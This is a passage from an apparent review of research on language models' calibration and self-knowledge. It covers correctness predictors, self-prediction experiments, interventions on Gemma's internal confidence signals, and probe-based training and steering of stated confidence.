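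With the same amount of training data, an 8-billion-parameter model predicted Llama3-70B's correctness slightly better than Llama3-70B did. It predicted Qwen2.5-72B's correctness less well than Qwen2.5-72B did, but training it on all eight records closed that gap. This general model also predicted Qwen3-8B's correctness better than a Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835.

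Part of the general model's lead comes from training on eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor until they stopped improving, the general model had an AUROC of 0.912 for Llama3.1-8B and the single-record model had 0.894. This cut the lead from 0.033 to 0.018.

The general model transferred well to models left out of its training. On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. On Qwen3-32B, the general model and the model's own predictor were practically equal. Transfer doesn't always work this well. *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an uncertainty predictor trained on Gemma4-4B worked almost as well on Qwen3.5-4B as one trained on Qwen3.5-4B itself, but transfer in the other direction was clearly worse.

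The general model transferred less well to a new dataset than to a new model. After training on MMLU, it ranked TriviaQA answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration was worse (ECE 0.105 against 0.023). Recalibrating its scores on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031. P(IK) showed the same pattern on arithmetic, where the order of the scores carried over but their overall level didn't.

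Recalibration can also help when the answering model changes. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) applied a general correctness model to Olmo 3 7B as Olmo's knowledge changed. On TriviaQA, recalibration cut the correctness model's ECE from 0.181 to 0.035 and left its AUROC at 0.869.

### Which inputs carry the signal

Xiao and colleagues trained versions of the predictors on only part of the input to find out which information they use. The table shows AUROC for predicting whether Llama3.1-8B's answers on MMLU are correct.

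| What the predictor sees | Trained on Llama3.1-8B's record | Trained on eight records |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone provides most of the signal. For the general model, it accounts for 0.28 of the 0.39 by which the full version beats chance. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) controls for cues in the question and likewise finds that the model's own contribution to predicting its errors is much smaller than earlier work reported.

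The chosen option adds another 0.07, because the predictor can compare it with its own knowledge of the subject. The full response adds about 0.04. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to wording, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and "4". But some of the gain may come from the working, since a predictor given a long maths solution can check it for mistakes.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested how much a predictor can learn from the questions alone. They kept the original grades but replaced the model's answers in the training data with incorrect options, so that only the questions could explain the grades. This predictor did about as well as a probe on the unmodified network, but much worse than a predictor trained on the real answers. Knowing which questions are hard therefore helps, but good predictors also learn to judge the answer.

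Knowing which model gave an answer helps the general model only slightly in predicting whether the answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues tested this with the version that sees only the question and the chosen option, so it can't identify the answering model from its writing style. When they removed the answering model's name from the prompt, AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847, still well above the 0.810 of the predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B alone. They emphasise learning from each model's past successes and failures, but this result suggests that the general model mostly learned which questions are hard for language models and which answers are likely to be right.

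### Correctness is a fact about the world

These experiments are the strongest evidence that trained confidence can come from a separate predictor. Qwen3-8B predicts the correctness of Llama and Gemma very well without access to their output distributions. A model trained on its own graded answers could likewise learn to predict its correctness without using its own output distribution.

But the experiments don't show that a model lacks access to its own output distribution. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world, so a model can accurately report how likely it was to name Sydney as the capital of Australia and still fail to predict whether that answer is right.

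A model with perfect access to its own distribution could easily predict its own correctness less well than another model does. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and these answers are right 80% and 60% of the time, respectively. If it reports those probabilities perfectly, its AUROC is only 0.62. An outside model without access to the probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.82 if it could correctly judge whether the answers to 40% of the questions were right and gave the rest the same middling score.

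Hiding the response makes the comparison fairer, but the models still predict correctness. A more direct test would train Llama and Qwen to predict how often Llama repeats its most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Binder and colleagues' experiments, in which models predict their own behaviour, are closer to this design.

Training on correctness can also produce a signal that follows the model's own opinion. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) found a direction in each of four models' activations that separated right answers from wrong ones in one subject, either maths or film trivia. Lu also asked the models whether their own answers were correct. When applied to the other subject, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model had confidently endorsed above right answers it had confidently rejected, in all eight comparisons.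 A model's later judgement of an answer differs from its probability of giving that answer, but both are facts about the model.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, looked for the output distribution itself in trained confidence. They trained ten open models, each with an added output that gives a number, to predict the probability they would assign to the right option of a multiple-choice question. They then compared the predictions with how concentrated the model's probabilities were:

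$$\text{concentration} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a concentration of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so the two quantities can differ sharply.

On questions similar to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than concentration. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained and tested on different kinds of arithmetic, its predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with concentration. On medical questions about specialties outside the training set, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with concentration, and the model predicted success on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed concentration more closely than accuracy when the models were tested on science or medicine.

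Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of self-knowledge. In their account, a model predicts its correctness on familiar questions from what it has learned about its own record of right and wrong answers, much as an outside observer could, and on unfamiliar questions from how concentrated its distribution over answers is. This would explain how a separate predictor can do so well on MMLU even if models can also use their own distributions.

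The evidence that the model reads its own probabilities is incomplete, because the experiments didn't test whether a second model could learn to make the same predictions. A general estimate of question difficulty would also tend to track how concentrated the model's answers are more closely than how accurate they are, since it doesn't separate the model's false firm beliefs from its true ones. A correlation of 0.94 would be high for such an estimate, but it could occur because models are often sure of the same answers.

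## Training models to predict their own behaviour

Models are barely better at predicting their own correctness than another model's. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict what their answers would be, rather than whether those answers would be correct. If a model predicts that it will name Sydney as the capital of Australia, and then does, its prediction is right even though its answer is wrong.

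### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues recorded how each model answered ordinary prompts, such as a sequence of numbers to continue or a multiple-choice question. They then put the same prompt inside a hypothetical question ("Suppose you were asked the following") and asked about one property of the answer, such as its second character, whether it was an even number, or whether it was the more wealth-seeking of two options. If they had asked for the answer itself, the model could have ignored the word "suppose" and answered the prompt. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

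The researchers fine-tuned each model to predict properties of its own responses on six datasets, then tested it on the same properties with six other datasets. For example, a model might train to predict the second character of its completion of a Wikipedia passage, then have to predict the second character of the next animal it would add to a list. For comparison, the researchers trained other models on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The table shows accuracy on the new datasets for Meta's Llama 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

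| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. As in the correctness experiments, let $g$ be GPT-4o's general advantage as a predictor and $h$ the advantage of predicting oneself, now in percentage points of accuracy:

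$$h - g = 48.5 - 31.8 = 16.7, \qquad h + g = 49.4 - 36.6 = 12.8$$

This makes $h$ about 15 points and $g$ about −2. Accuracy and AUROC aren't directly comparable, but this effect is much bigger than the roughly 0.01 for correctness. GPT-4 also predicted itself better than other models did. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points.

Before this training, only GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour slightly better than always guessing the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues take this as evidence that the models hadn't already memorised facts about themselves, although a model could have learned such facts without being able to use them.

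### Calibration without frequencies in the training data

The self-predictions also contained information about answers a model gives only some of the time. In the Australian example, the second character of the model's reply is "a" half the time (for "Canberra"), "y" 35% of the time ("Sydney") and "t" 15% of the time ("It is Canberra"). Binder and colleagues compared frequencies like these with the token probabilities the model gave to each character when it predicted its own reply, rather than with percentages it wrote out as text.

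For Llama 70B on the animal sequences, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency fell from 23.0 percentage points to 8.7 after training. A different model trained on Llama's records only reduced the gap to 21.3 points. The trained models were also calibrated for their second and third most likely behaviours. GPT-4o gave similar results across various properties, but the effects were weaker for Llama.

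The training data came from answers at temperature 0, so it contained no frequencies. For the question about Australia, it would have shown "a" every time. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may simulate its whole distribution over replies instead of only the most likely one.

This result is decent evidence that Llama's predictions use information in Llama that the records don't contain. A predictor could also become calibrated using only the records, by spreading its probability over several answers when it can't tell which one the model gives most often. That answer is probably hardest to identify where the model's answers vary most. But the second model could have done this too, and its calibration barely improved.

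### Predictions after a change in behaviour

Binder and colleagues tested whether a model's predictions would change when its behaviour did. They took GPT-4o after its self-prediction training and trained it further to answer ordinary prompts as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had. This second round contained no hypothetical questions. The table shows how often the new model's predictions matched its old and new behaviour on held-out prompts where the two differed.

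| Property | Matched old behaviour | Matched new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% |
| Among certain options | 33.6% | 66.4% |
| Reported average | 21.7% | 35.4% |

(The reported average is not the simple mean of the rows above it.)

The questions about ethical stance and options have yes-or-no answers, so every prediction matches either the old behaviour or the new one, and the two figures add up to 100%. A general shift in behaviour could produce a high score on these questions. For example, if Claude's answers made GPT-4o less wealth-seeking overall, GPT-4o could score well just by saying "no" more often when asked whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option. The first-word result is harder to explain this way because there are many possible first words.

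This experiment is more informative about probability reports than the comparison with Llama. A model that had only learned facts about the old GPT-4o from records of its behaviour should have kept predicting the old behaviour. The predictions instead shifted towards the new behaviour, although nearly two-thirds of them were still wrong about it on the reported average.

### Longer answers

Self-prediction failed when the answer was long. For example, a model did no better than the baseline when asked about a property of a film review it would write. The training also didn't improve performance on other tests related to self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the ability has no practical use so far, because anyone who wants to know what a model would say can run it.

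Models also predict broader patterns in their behaviour poorly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own rates of behaviour on a range of evaluations. When they were given an abstract description of the evaluation, the correlation between their predictions and the actual rates was only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.19 when they saw their own past results and to 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. Claude Sonnet 4, using the same past results, did better at 0.28. The models were also no better at using their own past results than another model's, so the useful information seems to have come from the results.

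### Whether a self-advantage comes from similarity

Song and colleagues object that models trained on different data, or that learn differently, may be better at predicting different kinds of behaviour. Llama could therefore predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can because GPT-4o is less similar to Llama. They would accept this advantage as evidence of introspection only if the model also predicted itself better than a very similar model could, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

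They applied this standard to 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, without training any of them to report on themselves. In one experiment, they used pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, of which only one was grammatical. They measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two strings:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Then they asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English, and calculated a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". For each pair of models A and B, they correlated A's $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ with B's $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ across 294 sentence pairs that weren't too easy. If A has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a near-identical model's probabilities.

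Models' answers to questions about sentences correlated more strongly with the probabilities of more similar models, but a model's answers did not match its own probabilities any better than that similarity would predict. Asking a model and comparing its probabilities both usually identified the right sentence, but the two methods agreed only weakly (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model can evidently answer questions about language well without using the probabilities it gives to the sentences. An experiment on predicting the next word led to the same conclusion about self-comparison.

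These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, who also found little self-prediction before training. The objection about similarity applies to their comparison of Llama and GPT-4o, which differ in many ways, but it applies less to their experiment with changed behaviour. The old and new versions of GPT-4o are closely related, and the new version's predictions fit its own behaviour better than they fit the old version's. This is roughly the comparison Song and colleagues ask for, in a trained model, although it uses only prompts on which the two versions disagree.

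In other tasks, a model's similarity to the model it describes clearly matters. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned several models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B. Llama described its own features better than other models did, even larger ones, but the other models did better the more similar they were to Llama.

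Later comparisons have given conflicting results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Training improved each model's predictions of its own behaviour, but the other model predicted it just as well after training on the same data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. This also held for Google's Gemma 3 models, which had no hidden reasoning to draw on.

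*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to reconcile Binder's findings with Song's. It proposes that a model predicts itself better than others do because it can use its own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require awareness of how it is processing the prompt.

### Silent simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may silently run its normal answering process and then add one more step, which would fit this account. For example, a model asked for the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount" could work out internally that it would say "Fuji" and then find the "u".

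*Can LLMs Introspect?* argues that such a simulation involves privileged access but not strong introspection. The access is privileged because the report depends on internal states that aren't evident from the prompt alone. Strong introspection also requires second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another. A model that classifies a film review as positive also uses its internal states, but nobody takes this as evidence that it introspects on them.

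Simulation should still count as a way for a model to report its output distribution. The distribution is what the network computes from a prompt, and a silent simulation computes it again with largely the same weights. If the model gets a probability of 0.35 for "Sydney" this way and writes "35%", the report depends on the distribution and should change when the distribution does. A separate predictor could write the same number without that dependence. The report would be just as faithful if the model didn't represent the 0.35 as a fact about itself, although whether it does matters for theories of self-awareness.

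Simulation has limits as a source of probabilities. The model has to simulate the spread of its answers, because knowing that its most likely answer is "Canberra" isn't enough to know how likely that answer is. It also has to finish the simulation within the network's fixed number of layers. That may be feasible for the first word of a reply, but the probability of a long answer depends on a sequence of choices, each made after the previous one, which may be why self-prediction fails on film reviews. Token probabilities can also change considerably with the surrounding text, so the distribution the model simulates for a prompt inside a hypothetical question may differ from the one it has when someone actually gives it that prompt.

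A prediction from the prompt is also easy to mistake for access to internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined an experiment in which models predicted whether a fact they remembered or a contradicting claim in the prompt had more influence on their internal states. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three groups for the strength of the remembered fact 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% of the time. Any claim that a model reports its own probabilities needs a similar check.

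### Learning an opening word

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether a model can learn to answer questions about its output from ordinary training alone. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions from Dolly, a public set of instructions, to produce labels chosen at random from 50 options as the first or second word after each prompt. They then asked the model "What will my first word likely be?", which never appeared in the training. The fine-tuned model identified its labels better than the original model did.

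This fits the idea that one learned tendency can produce both an answer and a report about it. But the researchers let the model output only the 50 labels, and training had raised the probability of a particular label after each prompt. The model might therefore have given that label in response to almost any question about the prompt. Naphade and colleagues say that the model learned to associate prompts with answers. Binder and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by asking about a property of the answer, such as its second character, so the model can't succeed just by repeating the answer.

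A useful control would be to ask the fine-tuned Qwen for another model's likely first word. If it gave its own label again, its apparent self-knowledge would just be the trained reply repeated in answer to a different question. The experiment also doesn't test whether the model can distinguish a first word it would use 35% of the time from one it would use 80% of the time.

Another of their experiments used probabilities but no training. Models predicted how likely they would be, after reasoning about an ethical dilemma, to choose each of two actions. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual probabilities than its immediate judgements were. However, the model also stated those eventual probabilities itself, at the end of its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure how often it would choose each action.

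### Explanations that follow the model's current behaviour

Training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found that a model's descriptions can match its changed behaviour even when the training labels are not updated to reflect the change.

In their main experiment, they added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without the hint. They made the labels once, from the original model's answers. To stop those answers from changing too much, they added a penalty to the loss:

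$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(e \mid q) + \lambda\,\text{KL}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

averaged over the training examples. Here $e$ is the correct explanation for question $q$, $p_0$ and $p$ are the original and current models' probabilities for an answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical.

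The answers still changed somewhat. On held-out questions where the original and current behaviour called for different explanations, Qwen's explanation fitted the current behaviour better 79% of the time. The share was 82% for judging people's conduct in Reddit posts and 63% for refusing users' requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one.

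To test whether the changed behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on correct labels for the changed model. The fresh copy's explanations matched the changed model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, while the changed model's own explanations matched about 88% of the time, even though it had learned from outdated labels. This is good evidence that neither the labels nor the similarity between the models can alone account for the changed model's accuracy, because the fresh copy had better labels and started from the same weights.

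A Qwen model trained entirely on Llama-3.1-8B's labels still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's, even though the two models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. However, training on Llama's labels reduced Qwen's accuracy about itself from 88% to 69%.

The explanations also covered behaviour that Qwen learned from other training. In one experiment, the researchers added invented science questions to the explanation training, with answers but no explanations. Qwen then explained its behaviour on these questions with 90.5% accuracy, while a version that hadn't trained on them explained that behaviour only at chance. The explanations also reflected changes caused by training on real conversations or on more emotionally warm replies. The extra training ran alongside the explanation training, so these results don't show that explanations would reflect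 a change made months later. Binder and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o is better evidence for that, because the change came afterwards.

Answering and explaining seem to rely on shared computations inside the network. Guo and colleagues copied activations between prompts and measured the effect on both the explanation and the answer given with the hint. Across positions in the network, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the original. The connection was less clear for the answer given without the hint, appearing in only one of the two copying directions.

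### When this works and what it means for probabilities

Guo and colleagues state in their conference abstract that the effect occurs only when the training explanations stay sufficiently similar to the model's behaviour throughout training. The full paper supports a weaker version of this condition. When they regenerated the labels at every step so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at a share of 0.7 or more and disappeared at 0.6 or less.

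But they ran this test at five times their usual learning rate, because at the usual rate wrong labels did little damage. So 0.7 is not a general threshold, and the experiment with Llama's labels worked with much lower agreement. Higher learning rates also made Qwen's behaviour drift further from the labels, yet increased its advantage in describing its current behaviour. With LoRA, the behaviour drifted less than in full training, but the effect appeared only when the added matrices were fairly large. Agreement between labels and behaviour seems to help, but it is neither strictly necessary nor enough. Guo and colleagues call their account incomplete.

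The experiments didn't test probability reports. If the effect carries over, researchers could compute confidence targets once and still get reports of the model's current probabilities, provided they use a penalty to limit how much its answers change. Direct Confidence Alignment, which trained models to state the probability of their answer's letter, used fixed targets without such a penalty, and Llama's letter probabilities shifted substantially during training. Adding the penalty would be an obvious experiment. Direct Confidence Alignment's use of LoRA could also be a problem, depending on the size of the LoRA matrices.

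Probabilities may well be harder to track than the answers in Guo and colleagues' experiments. The explanation "the answer would change to B" stays correct as long as the model still answers B, but the probability of B could fall from 0.90 to 0.60 without changing the answer. The labels also have to vary. Guo and colleagues warn that if a model nearly always behaves the same way, it can learn to give the same explanation every time. Similarly, Gemma 3 4B learned to write 95% when nearly all its targets were high.

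The results also give no reason to expect that training on correctness would produce faithful reports. Llama's labels could substitute for Qwen's because both described what a model would do, and Qwen could fit many of them by working out its own answer. That wouldn't be enough to fit labels that mark answers as right or wrong.

A direct test would train a model to report fixed answer probabilities while limiting changes to its answers. It would then train the model on ordinary examples that shift its answer probabilities, and ask for its confidence again. A copy of the original model, trained on the same confidence labels but not on the new examples, would show how much of any change in the reports could come from the labels alone.

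## What stated confidence draws on inside the network

A model's confidence reports can follow its current answers without showing which internal signals the reports depend on. To find those signals, researchers change the network's activations while it runs and check whether the stated confidence changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had no special training in stating confidence.

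Gemma received a new prompt containing its own answer to a TriviaQA question, followed by a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Gemma had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

Gemma might compute its confidence from the question and answer only when asked for a rating. Or it might form an estimate as soon as the answer ends and retrieve it when a rating is needed. The network's state at the line break after the answer can help distinguish these possibilities, because the request for a rating comes later in the prompt and can't affect that state.

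### From the answer to the rating

Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations at one position. To find a direction for confidence, the researchers took Gemma's average activations for 25 answers with the highest rating and subtracted its average activations for 25 with the lowest. They used only correct answers, so the direction couldn't simply separate right from wrong. Adding this direction at the line break raised Gemma's rating and subtracting it lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the colon just before the rating, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

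Patching copies activations from one run into another. Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the answer's tokens with average values, which hid the answer from the network and lowered the rating to the bottom of the scale. They then patched in the original activations at the line break, one layer only. In layer 25, this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same at the next token recovered none.

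The line break seems to hold something specific to confidence, not just the answer for later layers to judge. The researchers tested this by swapping line-break states between questions. When they put the state from a low-rated answer into a run with a high-rated answer, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than the general disruption caused by swapping states between two answers with similar ratings.

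Attention blocking stops one position from attending to another. In a short prompt that asked Gemma for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the final colon from attending to the line break after the answer changed about 21% of ratings, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer changed only about 10% of ratings, the same as blocking an unimportant token. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed about 20%, and this effect peaked earlier, in layers 22 to 28. Gemma therefore seems to compute its confidence just after the answer and retrieve it later.

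Information about the answer also reaches the rating by other routes. In the longer prompt, blocking all later tokens from attending to the answer changed 70% of ratings, and allowing only the line break to attend to it still changed 40%. Blocking the direct path from the line break to the final colon had no effect in that prompt, probably because the information also travels through the hundred or more tokens in between.

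Patching and swapping gave similar results with other prompts and datasets, with Qwen 2.5 7B, and with Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But replacing the line-break state with an average didn't disrupt Magistral's ratings. The model's written reasoning seems to hold the same information in many places.

### How much token probabilities explain

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's ratings simply reflect its token probabilities. They recorded the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens when Gemma first gave the answer and summarised them in six ways: the mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. All six together predicted only 10% of the variance in the ratings. They then added the activations at the line break to the regression and measured the improvement:

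$$R^2_{\text{gain}} = R^2_{\text{both}} - R^2_{\text{log-probabilities}}$$

At layer 40, the gain was 0.38. The activations therefore explained 38% of the variance on top of the 10% from the log-probabilities.

The researchers also steered, patched and averaged the state at the last token before the answer, which produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. None of these changes affected the ratings. The researchers conclude that Gemma's confidence is a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question, which they call a second-order account. If Gemma had answered "Sydney" with a probability of 0.35, its rating would depend mostly on how well Sydney fit the question, and only weakly on the 0.35.

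The 10% is strong evidence that Gemma's ratings describe its token probabilities poorly, though it is slightly less extreme given that Gemma's ratings of the same answers under a different prompt predicted only 40% of the variance. The 38% is harder to interpret. Another regression with different settings predicted about 75% of the variance from the line-break state, so the figure depends a lot on the method. Layer 40 also comes after the layers where steering worked and where the information moved to the final colon. Some of the information the regression uses there may not affect the rating, and confidence was also readable at positions where steering had no effect.

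The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.75, slightly higher than the 0.71 for Gemma's ratings, so a richer evaluation isn't necessarily better.

The experiments also don't show whether the ratings depend on the answer probability, because none of the six measures captures it. Kumaran and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with repeated samples, so the ratings could still follow how often Gemma gives an answer in any wording.

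The failed intervention before the answer shows that the rating doesn't depend on the stored state that produced the answer's first token, but the rating could still use the output distribution in other ways. The network could compute similar probabilities again at later positions, as in the silent simulation that Binder and colleagues suggest. It could also use the probabilities of the answer's second and later tokens, which come from states within the answer. Steering at the last answer token did change the ratings.

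### Training models to state what a probe reads

A model's activations often predict whether its answer is right much better than its stated confidence does. The 2022 probe by Lin and colleagues used embeddings from a different GPT-3 model, but newer probes use activations from the model that gives the answer. Researchers can then train that model to state the probe's output as its confidence.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on TriviaQA for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The probe predicted correctness from the model's state between its reasoning and its answer. For Qwen, the probe had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.015 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, another factual dataset, it had an ECE of 0.014, compared with 0.529 for stated confidence.

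To train the model to state the probe's scores, the researchers sampled 20 responses to each training question and scored each response with the probe. They then replaced every stated confidence in the response, including any in the reasoning, with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen wrongly named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe scored this answer 0.665, so they changed 85% to 66% in the training text. A second language model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number, and the researchers fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The fine-tuned model could state its confidence without the probe.

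They compared the probe's scores with other targets in the same procedure and with *ConfTuner*'s loss. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and the average over three factual datasets not used in training.

| Training target | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | Other datasets: ECE | Other datasets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
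| Share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Share of samples with the same answer | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Correctness, with *ConfTuner*'s loss | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe's score for the response | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The original model got only about 26% of the questions in the other datasets right, so lowering its confidence on every question would have removed much of the calibration error. The rise in AUROC is smaller but harder to explain by a general drop in confidence. *ConfTuner* had the best AUROC on the new datasets, so a probe isn't clearly better than training directly on correctness.

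Surprisingly, the probe's scores worked better as training targets than the share of right samples, even though that share was the more accurate estimate of how often the model gets a question right. To find out why, Xi and colleagues trained two more versions, each combining the order of one set of targets with the values of the other. ECE on the new datasets was 0.145 with the probe's order and the sample shares' values, and 0.233 with the sample shares' order and the probe's values. The order therefore accounts for most of the benefit. They suggest that a model can learn the probe's order because its internal state already contains it, whereas it has to memorise other differences in accuracy question by question.

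The probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer. Among several responses to the same question, its AUROC was only 0.650, and choosing the response it scored highest was barely better than taking the most common answer. This is consistent with the good results from giving every response to a question the same target. Much of the trained confidence could therefore reflect how familiar or difficult a question is.

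Training on the probe's scores also improved calibration on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, it reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.085 to 0.023. On MMLU-Pro, which the training didn't include, it reduced ECE from 0.127 to 0.058, while training on the share of sampled answers that were correct resulted in an ECE of 0.130.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the TriviaQA probe still tended to rank right answers above wrong ones, but its probabilities were no longer calibrated. This test used the probe itself, so it doesn't show what confidence the trained model would have stated. But a model that had learned to imitate the probe would have no obvious way to correct the probe's miscalibrated probabilities.

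Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found a similar split on difficult contest maths, using Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning for calibration. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. Even after calibration training, the model's activations contained information about correctness that its stated confidence didn't convey. But the probe's ECE was 0.143, slightly worse than the 0.125 for stated confidence after rescaling. On forecasting questions, with a different model, the probe's advantage was in calibration instead. Its ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence, while the two AUROCs were almost equal.

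Cacioli (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, used probe scores to train eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, most stated confidence was between 95% and 99%, although probes on seven of the models had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88. In the models with up to 32 billion parameters, training recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap. On two datasets not covered in training, AUROC was 0.757 (Natural Questions) and 0.834 (PopQA).

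Probe scores vary smoothly, so they may avoid the problem in Cacioli's earlier experiment, where Gemma 3 4B learned to write almost only 5% and 95%. However, some of the best results, including the one at 70 billion parameters and an AUROC of 0.862 on GSM8K, come from the probabilities the model gives to possible confidence tokens, not from the number it writes. Someone reading only the text wouldn't get the full benefit.

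*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* trains a probe on the model's state after it has answered, then trains a second predictor to estimate the probe's output from the state before the answer. The second predictor can warn of low confidence before the model generates an answer, but this training doesn't teach the model to state its confidence.

### Steering the number while the model runs

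Steering can also bring stated confidence closer to a probe's estimate without any training. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, first used a probe to predict from the question how often the model would get it right. They then steered the model while it rated its confidence in a separate run:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction that raises stated confidence, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Tests on other questions showed which strength produced each average stated confidence. If the probe predicted 35%, the program used the strength that normally made the model state about 35%.

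On competition maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. These errors aren't directly comparable with most others, because Miao and Ungar averaged 50 ratings per question and compared that average with the share of 50 attempts that were right.

A direction found on maths also changed stated confidence on other subjects. For Llama on TriviaQA, changing its strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised average stated confidence from 6% to 77%. For Qwen, the range was only 53% to 64%. This shows that a way of adjusting confidence can transfer to other subjects, but good calibration also requires a probe whose estimates transfer.

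Steering is easy to switch off and doesn't change the model's weights. However, it requires access to the activations every time someone wants a confidence estimate, whereas a model trained on probe scores can state its confidence in ordinary text without that access. Steering also doesn't teach the model to assess itself. The probe determines the number the model writes, so good calibration here is evidence about the probe.

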